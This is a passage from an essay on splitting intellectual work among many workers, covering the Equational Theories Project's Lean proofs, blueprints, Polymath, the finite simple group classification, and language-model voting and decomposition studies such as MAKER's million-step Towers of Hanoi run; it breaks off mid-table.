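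The task was to find out which laws imply which others. For example, the commutative law does not imply the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, and one counterexample is enough to prove this. Let x ◇ y be the average of x and y, which is the same in either order. Then (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 = 0 ◇ 4 = 2, but 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) = 0 ◇ 2 = 1.

Other implications are true. For example, the law x = y ◇ z implies every other law. The left-hand side can be any element while the right-hand side stays the same, so all elements of the set must be equal, and every law holds in a set with only one element.

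The project took the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. Pairing each with every other gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Each question is a self-contained sub-task, since anyone who has the two laws has the whole question. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than fifty people contributed and that they had settled every question by 14 April 2025.

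They did not need 22 million proofs:

| | True implications | False implications |
|---|---|---|
| Total, counting each law's implication of itself | 8,178,279 | 13,855,357 |
| Proved directly | 10,657 | 586,925 |

The rest follow from these. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Also, 1,496 of the laws force all elements to be equal, as x = y ◇ z does. Each of them implies all 4,694 laws, which accounts for about 7 million of the 8.2 million true implications. A single operation that obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 is a counterexample to 459,400 implications. A program tried all of the about 4.3 billion operations on sets of two to four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time, and 524 of them were enough to refute 13.6 million implications.

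The volunteers mostly divided the work by method. One person might look for counterexamples of a particular form while another runs an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for a derivation of one law from another. Bolan and colleagues call the project "highly modular" because a contributor could use a single technique on a small set of implications without understanding the others' work.

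By 16 October, within seven weeks of the start, only 362 implications were still unknown. Settling those and putting the last proofs into checkable form took another six months. Perhaps two dozen of the false implications each needed their own delicate construction. For the hardest, several people spent several months combining many of the project's techniques and wrote just over 4,000 lines of code. For operations on finite sets, one question and its mirror image are still open despite a great deal of effort.

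The project is very good evidence that strangers can split a problem of this kind, but the organisers had chosen the problem because it suited a crowd. No other team did the same work without splitting it, so nobody knows what was lost by splitting it.

### What Lean checks and what people still check

The volunteers wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean translates each proof into a very simple logical language, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. Programs of this kind are called proof assistants. Anyone could claim a task on the project's website, where software let only one person hold each task at a time. Lean checked each submitted proof automatically, and an organiser reviewed the code.

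This mattered because many of the informal proofs contained serious errors, and one wrong result could have led to many more, since other results build on it. If somebody had "proved" that the commutative law forces all elements to be equal, the commutative law would have appeared to imply all 4,694 laws.

Ought's judges could not reliably tell whether a single step of an argument held. Lean checks each step, so a long argument in which every step is necessary is no weaker than a short one. It also doesn't matter who wrote the argument, so the project could take proofs from people without graduate training in mathematics. In one case ChatGPT guessed a set of rules for simplifying expressions under a certain law, and once someone had verified the rules, they settled every implication from that law. Otherwise, Bolan and colleagues got little from language models except help with writing software,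 and found automated provers much more effective. These were the models available to the public at the time, and newer ones are far better at mathematics.

However, Lean only checks that a proof establishes the statement it is given. If someone types a law with the brackets in the wrong place, Lean will accept a valid proof about the wrong law. Only a person who knows the intended law can catch this. Mistakes can also enter through the software around Lean. For instance, a program that miscounts the items in a list could set volunteers to work on conjectures that make no sense. Ordinary software, not Lean, extended the roughly 600,000 direct results to all 22 million.

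For these reasons the project needed maintainers, whom Bolan and colleagues compare to the senior scientists on a large experiment. They created the tasks, reviewed the definitions and helped people who were stuck, so they had to understand the project as a whole reasonably well. At first there were too few of them. Contributors developed their own theory of one basic structure before anyone realised that Lean's library already had one, and by then it wasn't worth rewriting the code.

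### Blueprints

The 22 million questions were already separate, but somebody has to divide an ordinary proof before a group can formalise it, which means rewriting it in Lean. The usual tool is a *blueprint*, a plan that breaks the proof into precisely stated lemmas, which are smaller results on the way to the main one. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes the blueprint as a network that links each lemma to the definitions and results it relies on and shows whether Lean has checked it.

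Suppose the theorem is that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6. A blueprint might have these lemmas:

- Of two consecutive numbers, one is even.
- Of three consecutive numbers, one is divisible by 3.
- A number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

Three people could prove these lemmas without hearing of the theorem. But if the planner had written the last lemma as "a number divisible by both a and b is divisible by a × b", the person assigned it would fail, because 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. The planner would then have to check what the proof of the theorem required and restate the lemma. The person who found the counterexample could not do this alone, because several true statements could replace the false one and only some of them would help prove the theorem.

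The best-known example is the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, which describes sets with few distinct pairwise sums. Tao was one of the mathematicians who proved it. According to *On a conjecture of Marton* (2023), he and Yaël Dillies set up the formalisation of the proof, and many volunteers finished it in three weeks, before the paper had gone to a journal. Tao posted lists of open tasks in an online forum and recorded who had claimed each one. Some volunteers were not experts and could prove a lemma without keeping the whole proof in mind.

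The people in charge still had much to work out after work began. Bolan and colleagues recall that the group spent much of the first few days deciding how to express Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the proof relies on. In their own project, the volunteers could not write a blueprint in advance because nobody yet had proofs to divide. They wrote pieces of it as they went, and revised the part on the hardest implication several times while formalising it.

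A published proof usually omits too much detail to be divided among contributors as it stands. *On a density conjecture about unit fractions* (2021) proves that any reasonably dense set of whole numbers contains some whose reciprocals add up to 1, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 do. An appendix describes the proof's formalisation in the proof assistant Lean, which took from January to July 2022. The blueprint, a detailed version of the proof written to guide this work, spelled out many "obvious" steps that mathematicians usually omit and rearranged some proofs to make them easier to formalise. Writing it required a thorough understanding of the proof but no knowledge of Lean.

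*Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a more recent group's experience. The theorem is, roughly, that one can recover a continuous repeating signal at almost every point by adding up simple waves. The group tried very briefly to work straight from the paper it was formalizing, then realised that it needed a detailed blueprint, which eventually had 179 lemmas. It also kept a table that matched the blueprint's notation with the names in the Lean code, particularly for definitions that appeared only inside a proof. Without such a table, a newcomer can understand a lemma but not know which names to use in the code.

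Formalised mathematics is accumulating quickly. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive that AI systems maintain, lists more than 200 imported projects, including the Freiman–Ruzsa theorem. Each lemma in a blueprint has a precise statement and an automatic check, so it can be given to a program as easily as to a person. But much of the thinking goes into writing the blueprint, as it did with de Prony's printed form, and the people who wrote the blueprints for these projects understood the proof or had spent a long time learning it.

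### Polymath, where everybody saw everything

Fifteen years before the Equational Theories Project, Timothy Gowers tried nearly the opposite approach. In January 2009 he asked on his blog whether a crowd could solve a hard mathematical problem publicly, according to Scientific American. Gowers pointed out that in most online collaborations each scientist does a small share of a larger project. He wanted many people to think about a single problem that was not already divided into parts.

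Participants in the first Polymath project found a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which can be pictured as noughts and crosses in many dimensions. If you fill any fixed fraction of the cells, however small, you can't avoid completing a line once there are enough dimensions. Participants posted half-formed ideas that everyone could read and answer. They wrote more than 1,000 comments in about seven weeks, and the project's timeline lists 23 people who made notable contributions. A later Polymath project lowered a known bound on gaps between prime numbers.

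In *The Polymath Project*, Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) found that a small percentage of participants wrote most of the content, but almost everyone contributed something that influenced the solution.

Those few people also made the others' contributions usable. Randall McCutcheon, for example, made helpful suggestions in the language of ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of moving systems. Not everybody could follow them, so Tao translated them into the language of combinatorics, which the others were using. In a question tree, a worker would have had to rely on the person above happening to know both languages.

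The Equational Theories Project combined checking in Lean with discussion like that used in Polymath. Bolan and colleagues correctly argue that the Polymath method could never have handled 22 million statements, because human moderators had to review every contribution and fit it in. But Lean could not have replaced Gowers's discussion either, since there was nothing to check until somebody had an idea. When the Equational Theories Project's programs got stuck, its volunteers worked on the difficult implications in separate discussions on a shared forum.

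### Hardwig's chain of reasons

If a proof is large enough, even the people in charge may be unable to follow every part, which raises the question of whether anybody knows that the theorem is true. The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, approached this question through ordinary cases of relying on experts. He believed in the theory of relativity and thought it was rational to do so, even though he had struggled with first-year calculus and doubted that he could ever understand the evidence.

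His explanation is that you can have good reasons to believe something if you have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. Suppose a physicist, A, has evidence for a claim, and B knows only that A has studied the matter properly. B's reasons are about A rather than the claim, so the case for the claim is no stronger after B hears of A's work. B could ask another expert, C, whether A is any good, but that only lengthens the chain, which has to end with someone who has the evidence.

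Hardwig argues that anyone who tried to judge everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. If being rational required judging for oneself, people would also become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them would rely on others for more and more.

In a large collaboration, though, the chain may not end with any single person. Hardwig discusses a physics experiment that took 99 people, none of whom had all the evidence. He thought that either only the group knows the result, or a person can know something "vicariously", by trusting others who have the evidence. Mathematicians had just produced a far larger example.

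### The enormous theorem

A group is a set with an associative operation, an element that changes nothing (as adding 0 does), and an inverse for each element that undoes its effect. The rotations of a square form a group of four elements. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification theorem places every finite simple group in one of three known families or among 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

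More than a hundred mathematicians worked on the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, without a central office. Daniel Gorenstein, who proposed a 16-step plan in 1971, was the nearest thing to a manager. He first estimated the proof at 5,000 to 10,000 pages, and later at 10,000 to 15,000. The University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* gives its length as about 20,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Gorenstein had the best overview of the proof, but his inability to say how long it was suggests that his overview was limited. Unlike de Prony, he divided a problem that he did not fully understand.

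*Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, 2023) draws on the historian Alma Steingart's account of how mathematicians checked one another's work on the classification of finite simple groups. Nobody has read the whole proof. Daniel Gorenstein admitted in a review that he had not followed one long paper in complete detail, and he later told an interviewer that the referee hadn't managed to either. The specialists knew that many of the papers contained errors, but considered them "local", meaning that an expert could repair them with known methods. They also argued that so many people had looked at the subject from so many angles that somebody would have noticed a serious mistake.

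Habgood-Coote and Tanswell point out that silence supports that argument only if competent people are searching and would report what they found. Gorenstein announced that the proof had been completed in February 1981, but the part about one class, the quasithin groups, rested on a faulty sketch. Two mathematicians published its replacement, which took about 1,000 pages, in 2004. As far as anyone knows, the theorem was right all along, but for 23 years the specialists did not have the proof that Gorenstein had announced. When one of them, John Thompson, was asked whether he could find a missing simple group if there were one, he said "Absolutely not".

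### Who knows it

One response is that perhaps nobody knows the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard complains that the proof available to outsiders still relies on papers that cite other papers that were never published. He says that if people cannot reproduce the research, it isn't science. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think his worry is reasonable, but they defend a different view.

They hold that the community of group theorists knows the proof in the way that NASA knows how to build a space shuttle. One person there understands the fuel, another the software, and between them they know how to build it. The community doesn't need a mind of its own for this. Individuals can then know that the theorem is true by relying on the community, just as newspaper readers rely on the physicists at CERN to know that the Higgs boson exists. This comes close to Hardwig's vicarious knowledge. Shieber's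 *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology* argues along similar lines from Babbage's account of divided mental labour, which de Prony's tables had inspired.

However, people who have all the pieces between them do not know the whole until someone connects the pieces. The four village leaders in the evacuation task also had the answer between them, but the groups usually chose the wrong town. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell allow for this by requiring that some of the mathematicians know how the parts fit together. By one estimate, about a dozen did.

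The view also conflicts with a requirement philosophers have often set, that a person must be able to survey a proof from beginning to end. This requirement became prominent after 1976, when a computer checked a huge number of cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell say that philosophers can drop such requirements, let a community meet them collectively, or deny that anyone has proved the classification. They prefer the second option, in which different people survey different parts of the proof and others survey the connections.

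Knowledge spread across a community in this way can disappear without anyone making a mistake. The mathematicians who did the work in the 1960s and 1970s are dying, and nobody wrote down some of the results that everyone in the field knew. A small group is therefore writing a second proof, of perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 pages, meant to correct the local errors and show how the parts fit together. By 2018 it had reached eight volumes.

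A complete Lean proof would remove most of the doubt about errors, because a reader would need to trust only the kernel and the people who wrote the definitions. But it would not by itself help anyone understand why the theorem is true. The Equational Theories Project met the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. One of its laws, x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z), forces all elements to be equal, and every known proof of this had come from a computer. The volunteers rewrote one of those proofs so that people could read it.

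## A million-step puzzle solved one step at a time

With Lean, volunteers find out at once whether a proof is correct. Most work has no such checker, and the usual substitute is to give several workers the same sub-task and compare their answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method with a small language model on a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call (a single request to the model) covered one move and started with no memory of earlier calls. Their system, MAKER, finished the puzzle without a mistake.

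The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. Disks of different sizes start stacked on the first of three pegs, and the player must move them all to the third, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and just over a million for twenty.

### How small errors multiply

If each step is right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the result, the chance of getting all s steps right is pˢ. A worker who is right 99 per cent of the time has practically no chance of getting through a million steps. A worker would need an error rate of no more than about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle.

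An early test with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, shows this compounding on a small scale. EleutherAI, a group that does open research on language models, gave it nested sums such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. GPT-3 either had to answer at once or could work out the innermost bracket first, rewrite the sum, and repeat until only a number remained. The depth of a sum is roughly the number of operations that must be done in sequence.

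| Depth | Answer at once | Answer in steps | In steps, if every level were as risky as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% | 44% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% | 29% |

Working in steps helped a great deal. Padding the direct question with spaces to the same length made the results slightly worse, so the gain didn't come just from the extra computing time a longer reply gives the model. But accuracy fell faster than multiplying the accuracy of the individual steps would predict, because each step included so much of the whole problem that the steps themselves became harder. GPT-3 had to copy out the rest of the sum at every step, and it lost brackets more often when there were more of them. At depth 3, 46 per cent of its replies were malformed.

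### One move per call

MAKER's steps stay about the same size however long the puzzle is. Every call receives the rules, the goal, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy has two instructions. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, from the third peg back to the first if necessary. If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. With two disks, this solves the puzzle in three moves:

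| Move | Instruction | First peg | Second peg | Third peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2, 1 | | |
| 1 | Move disk 1 clockwise | 2 | 1 | |
| 2 | Make the only other legal move | | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Move disk 1 clockwise | | | 2, 1 |

The lists run from bottom to top. The call returns its move and the resulting position, and ordinary software puts both into the next call's instructions. Those instructions describe the puzzle but leave out what happened before the previous move and how many moves remain. The call doesn't need that information, because the correct next move depends only on the current position and the previous move.

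According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), splitting a task is worthwhile when the benefit of starting fresh outweighs any information lost in handovers. Starting fresh helps because models make more mistakes as the text in front of them grows. In the Towers of Hanoi, handovers lose almost nothing because the complete position fits on a line or two. The programmers in Ought's relay, by contrast, sometimes inherited ten pages of notes.

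Splitting can also help when the handover is less complete. Anchan and Sen had a model reconcile a ledger in which some entries depended on much earlier ones. They measured how its accuracy fell over a long run and how much a handover hurt performance. From this they calculated that workers who each handled five transactions should do better than a single worker on ledgers of more than about ten transactions. Splitting did work better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but they did not test shorter ledgers to see where the advantage began.

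### Voting until one answer leads by k

A worker can still make mistakes after a fresh start, so MAKER collects several replies for each move. It counts identical replies as votes for the same answer and stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

The chance that the right answer wins follows from a simple comparison. Assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies agree with each other. With k = 3, the votes might come in as right, wrong, right, right, right, and the right answer wins by four to one. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and the reverse, and the wrong answer wins by four to one. The first sequence has three more right votes than wrong ones and the second has three more wrong than right, so the first is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely. The same holds for every other sequence and its mirror image. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ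 to 1, and the chance of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With k = 1 the first reply always wins, and the formula gives pˢ again. For a worker who is right 99 per cent of the time, it gives these results on the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead required (k) | Odds that one step is right | Wrong steps to expect | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | practically none |
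| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | practically none |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising k by one multiplies the odds by 99, which allows a task about 99 times as long. The necessary k therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, or 4.1 in the last row, so the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

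Less reliable workers need many more votes. For a 95 per cent chance of finishing, a worker who is right 90 per cent of the time needs a lead of 8 votes and about 10 votes per step, while one who is right 60 per cent of the time needs a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per step. If a worker is wrong more than half the time, and always in the same way, extra votes make the right answer less likely to win. When the worker is right 40 per cent of the time, the right answer wins 23 per cent of the time with a required lead of 3, and less than 2 per cent with a required lead of 10.

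### Why not give each worker more moves

Suppose each worker makes m moves before handing over. A vote now supports the right answer only if all m moves are right, which has probability pᵐ. Wrong votes scatter over many different answers, since workers can slip at different points. On a long stretch almost no two replies agree, and the voting goes on and on. Meyerson and colleagues put the total cost at roughly

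c × s × k / (pᵐ⁻¹ × (2p − 1)),

where c is the price of one move. The factor pᵐ⁻¹ makes the cost rise exponentially with m. If p is 0.99 and k stays the same, giving each worker 100 moves costs 2.7 times as much as giving each worker one, and 1,000 moves cost about 23,000 times as much.

But by this formula, ten moves per call cost only 9 per cent more than one. The formula also leaves out the cost of processing the rules and strategy again on every call, which would happen a tenth as often with ten moves per call. The formula is a good argument against very long stretches, but not for single-move calls. A somewhat coarser split might have been cheaper if the model stayed equally accurate.

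### Throwing away suspect replies

All this assumes that the votes are independent. If three replies contain the same mistake for the same reason, they give a lead of three but are worth no more than one vote. In the extreme case, where all the calls make the same mistake whenever one does, voting would remove none of the 10,486 errors in the table.

To reduce shared mistakes, MAKER discards some replies before counting them. It rejects any reply that is longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or in the wrong format. The format check also requires each of the 20 disks to appear exactly once in the new position. MAKER then requests another reply, which takes little computation because only one move has to be redone.

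A reply at step 539,011 shows why length is a warning sign. The smallest disk had just moved, so there should have been only one other legal move. The model overlooked that disk 2 was under disk 1 and listed three. It then repeated the same reasoning, at one point raising the possibility that it had misunderstood the order of the stacks, until it reached the 2,048-token limit for that reply. About one in a thousand short replies were wrong, compared with about one in ten of those over 700 tokens.

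Before the full run, the researchers tried 10,000 random steps twice and found none that was wrong both times. This is only weak evidence that errors were independent, because each trial probably contained a few dozen errors at most, so only a strong tendency to fail on the same steps would have shown up. The full run had over a million steps. If errors had been independent, at most one or two steps should have had two wrong replies in the first two rounds. Without the strict checks there were many more, and the checks removed some of them.

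### The run and its worst step

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write out long reasoning before answering. Its error rate was similar to that of some more advanced models, and it cost much less per move. The number of disks made little difference to its accuracy on a single move. They set k to 3, which is enough for a 95 per cent chance of success if p is at least about 99.6 per cent. Each move needed at least three replies, so the run took more than three million calls.

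The run ended with every disk in place and no wrong moves. Nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of voting, after which the number of undecided steps fell exponentially. Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg and put it on disk 13. Some replies read the third peg's list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto that peg.

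The wrong replies agreed on the move but not always on the resulting position. Some put disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other. MAKER compares both the move and the position, so it counted these as two different answers, which probably helped the right one. When the researchers drew more replies afterwards, the right answer's lead kept growing, so the vote was not simply lucky, but it was much closer than the average error rate would suggest.

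### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

In the Towers of Hanoi, the right answer was ahead in the end even on the worst step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried one-step calls on a puzzle where this is not so. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty cell between them, and the player has to swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, every call received the strategy. Even so, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, failed within 200 moves:

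| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting, k = 3 | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Most moves were easy, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. On those moves, adding votes makes the wrong answer more certain to win. Later calls don't correct the error, because each one treats the position it receives as correct, much as 41 programmers in Ought's relay inherited the same bug.

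*Odds Law* (2026) separates two effects of shared mistakes. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters settle on an answer no more sharply than about ten independent voters. But with enough votes the majority is still right, as long as the shared causes never push the chance of a right vote below half. A single step where they do ruins a long chain, and an average error rate measured on a sample of steps can easily miss that step.

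On the hard steps of Checkers Jumping, the model usually finds the right move but copies the board wrongly. o4-mini tends to drop one checker from a long row of identical letters. The disks in the Towers of Hanoi are numbered, which makes them easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of these errors, but they did not test this.

They also left out MAKER's checks on the replies, and doubt that such checks would catch errors of this kind. That doubt is fair in general, but a board with a missing checker is one cell too short, and a rule like MAKER's requirement that all 20 disks be present would reject it. Somebody would still have to know which property of a reply to check. The result is therefore strong evidence against voting alone, and weaker evidence against MAKER as a whole.

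The paper's own remedy, LEAD, gives the worker slightly more context. If several replies disagree about a move, it asks for the next eight moves instead of one, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts moves already made, then counts the moves the remaining sequences propose for the disputed step. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only half the time when asked for it directly. It got the move right 74 per cent of the time when it started one move earlier and every time when it started two moves earlier, so a step can be hard mainly because the task was split just before it.

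To get this improvement, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution with 13 checkers of each colour, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. Different models had trouble with different steps, so a vote among several models might avoid errors on some of the hard ones.

### What single models manage unaided

The case for splitting a problem depends on how far one model gets alone. Meyerson and colleagues started from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Apple researchers in which the leading models solved the Towers of Hanoi with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models received an exact procedure for a ten-disk version with shuffled labels, and their accuracy still collapsed on long sequences. The pattern fitted an accumulation of small random errors, which suggests that the failures came from carrying out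 the procedure rather than from misunderstanding it.

Single models have improved quickly, though. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many simple steps a model can carry out in one turn, and found more than 2,100 for GPT-5 with reasoning mode, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Towers of Hanoi. All six solved the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had any success on the fourth. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones probably have higher limits.

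None of the six models could write out the million-move solution to the 20-disk puzzle in a single reply, however well it reasoned. A context window limits how much text a model can handle at once, and the largest among the six was 1,048,576 tokens. That leaves one token per move, and writing down a move takes several, so the work would have to be split in some way.

A model allowed to write a program could solve the puzzle with a few lines of code. Pushkin and Abbé cite work in which models that failed to write out the moves wrote such code correctly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say they chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out very long tasks, not because anyone needs the solution.

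### What the workers did not have to find

The researchers supplied the two-line strategy, which played the same role for MAKER as the printed form did for de Prony's clerks. MAKER went further in one respect. It ran a single chain of over a million steps, each dependent on the one before, whereas de Prony's clerks started afresh every 200 lines. It relied on voting to keep every error out of the chain.

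Voting by exact match also works only when each step has one right answer. If ten people each write the next sentence of a report, all ten may be good, but no two will be the same. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model decide which answers mean the same thing, but that decision can also be wrong, and the formula does not account for such errors.

EleutherAI had also given GPT-3 word problems with five possible answers each, along with worked examples whose steps were less explicit. GPT-3 got between 21 and 22 per cent right, where guessing would give 20. Each step in the examples could require a formula, such as distance equals speed times time, that the written solutions often did not state.

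Meyerson and colleagues made a small start on tasks that do not come already split into parts. In a trial with long multiplication, gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to break up each problem and voted on the proposals as well as on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication suits this method because it breaks into smaller multiplications and additions whose results can be combined by a fixed rule.

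## Teams of language models on tasks whose parts depend on each other

Workers can calculate the parts of a long multiplication separately. In many other problems the parts constrain each other, and how well such a problem splits depends on how many parts somebody has to consider at once. Computer scientists use *treewidth* to measure that number.

### Counting what someone must hold at once

To find the treewidth of a problem, draw a point for each unknown and join two points if some constraint involves both. Suppose a house needs wiring, plastering, painting and a carpet within one week, each on a later day than the job before. The unknowns are the four days. The drawing is a chain, because each job constrains only its neighbours. Three workers can plan the week with two jobs each:

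| Worker | First job, with free days | Second job, with free days | What the worker passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wiring: Monday, Wednesday | Plastering: Tuesday, Thursday | Plastering can be on Tuesday or Thursday |
| 2 | Plastering: Tuesday, Thursday | Painting: Wednesday, Friday | Painting can be on Wednesday or Friday |
| 3 | Painting: Wednesday, Friday | Carpet: Tuesday, Thursday | The carpet has to be on Thursday |

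The workers then pass their answers back up the chain. If the carpet is to be laid on Thursday, the painting has to be done on Wednesday, the plastering on Tuesday and the wiring on Monday. A hundred jobs would need more workers, but still no worker would have to think about more than two jobs.

This works only if the workers pass along every possible day instead of choosing one. If the first worker had booked the electrician for Wednesday and the plasterer for Thursday, which would have worked for those two jobs, the painter would have come on Friday and nobody could have laid the carpet that week.

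Suppose a host is planning a ten-course dinner and has ten recipes for each course. If each course only has to suit the one before, nine helpers can each compare 100 pairs of recipes, or 900 in all. If every course has to suit every other, one person has to consider all ten courses together and, in the worst case, go through 10¹⁰ (ten billion) menus. Checking a finished menu is still easy to divide, since 45 people could each judge one pair of courses.

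The exact definition of treewidth puts the unknowns into overlapping groups, one for each worker. Every constraint must fit inside at least one group. The groups must form a tree in which those containing a given unknown make up a connected part, so that their workers can agree on its value. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, for the grouping that makes that group as small as possible. It is 1 for the house and 9 for the dinner.

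Treewidth depends partly on how one writes the problem down. A budget for the whole dinner can be written as one constraint linking all ten courses, or as a chain in which each helper needs only the possible totals so far. Treewidth also does not measure how long workers take to agree. The plain ring in the network-colouring experiment has a treewidth of only 2, yet the students were slower on it than on rings with extra links. Somebody also has to know the constraints to draw the graph. None of the village leaders in the evacuation task could have drawn a link between the river and the dam, because no leader knew about both.

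### Splitting puzzles along their constraints

*An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to divide work for language models. One of its tests, SAT-Bench, consists of logic puzzles written as stories, and the model must find a set of yes-or-no values that meets every condition. A program grouped the unknowns so that the largest group was as small as possible. The model then filled in values over several rounds. When a condition failed, the model saw only the conditions in the same group, while in the comparison runs it saw all of them.

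| Model | Solved with all conditions shown | Solved with one group shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.5% | 36.5% |

Without the grouping, the models could handle a higher treewidth if there were few groups, or many groups if the treewidth was low.

In a second test, Spider, a model must turn a question into a database query. The tables are the points, and the links between them are the lines. Each call received the question, part of the database and the previous call's output. Accuracy was 56.1 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent for a method in which the model explores several reasoning paths.

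However, the models in these tests effectively had the whole problem. On SAT-Bench, they received the full story in every round, and the story describes all the conditions. The gain therefore shows that it helps to point a model to the conditions that matter now, but not that the model can do without the others. SAT-Bench also supplies each puzzle in logical form, so nobody had to discover the constraints. Zhou and colleagues accept that an ordinary solver can handle such puzzles directly, and that ambiguous questions or vague background information often make a complete logical version impossible.

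### When the model makes the split

In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) had the language model Llama 3 70B split each problem into sub-problems. They told it that it manages several workers who will see neither the original problem nor the other sub-problems, so its description of each sub-problem must include everything the worker needs. A worker can split its sub-problem further. Another model call then merges the answers.

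If one sub-problem needs the answer to another, the manager uses a label in place of that answer, as in "Reverse the following list: {P-1}". The software replaces the label with the answer once it is ready. This works when the dependence runs in one direction, but it would not help with the ten-course dinner, where each choice may have to change in response to any other.

The researchers compared this with methods that solve the problem in one piece and choose among several attempts, so that both sides used similar amounts of computation. Splitting won only on longer lists:

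| Task | Worked examples in the instructions | Where splitting began to win |
|---|---|---|
| Join one letter from each word | The same task, with lists of other lengths | Between 20 and 50 words |
| Join one letter from each word | Other tasks | Between 10 and 20 words |
| Replace words by their lengths and reverse the order | Other tasks | Between 5 and 7 words |

Splitting a problem helps only if the chance of splitting it correctly, multiplied by the chance of merging the answers correctly, exceeds the chance of solving it directly. This explains why short problems don't benefit. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of solving a problem directly, a 90 per cent chance of splitting it correctly and a 90 per cent chance of merging the answers correctly. With five sub-problems, and a 95 per cent chance of solving each, its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95⁵, or about 63 per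 cent. With ten such sub-problems, it falls to about 48 per cent.

This calculation assumes that one wrong piece makes the answer wrong, but the merging call could also repair mistakes. It saw the larger problem along with the pieces, and its instructions encouraged it to correct them. Sometimes the manager got the label wrong, and a worker received "Reverse the following list:" with no list. In such cases the merging call tended to ignore the pieces and try the whole problem itself. Some of the successes may therefore have come from a call that saw the whole problem. The lists are also very easy to divide, since they can be cut between any two words.

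On harder questions, models seem to need people to show them how to split the work. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes DOLORES, a system in which a model writes short programs. Some lines are ordinary code, some put a question to a language model, and some start another copy of DOLORES on a smaller task. One task was to find the percentage of dice rolls in a set of game transcripts that were fours. DOLORES gave each of eight episodes to a separate copy, which returned the number of rolls and the number of fours. The totals were 26 fours in 1,188 rolls, or 2 per cent. Asking for counts was important because averaging eight percentages would give a short episode as much weight as a long one.

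The researchers wrote 5 to 10 examples of such splits for each of four benchmarks, based on how they themselves would have solved similar questions. They then removed the examples, or replaced them with written principles for splitting a task, and tested the system with Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025:

| Benchmark (scores out of 100) | With examples | Without examples | With principles instead |
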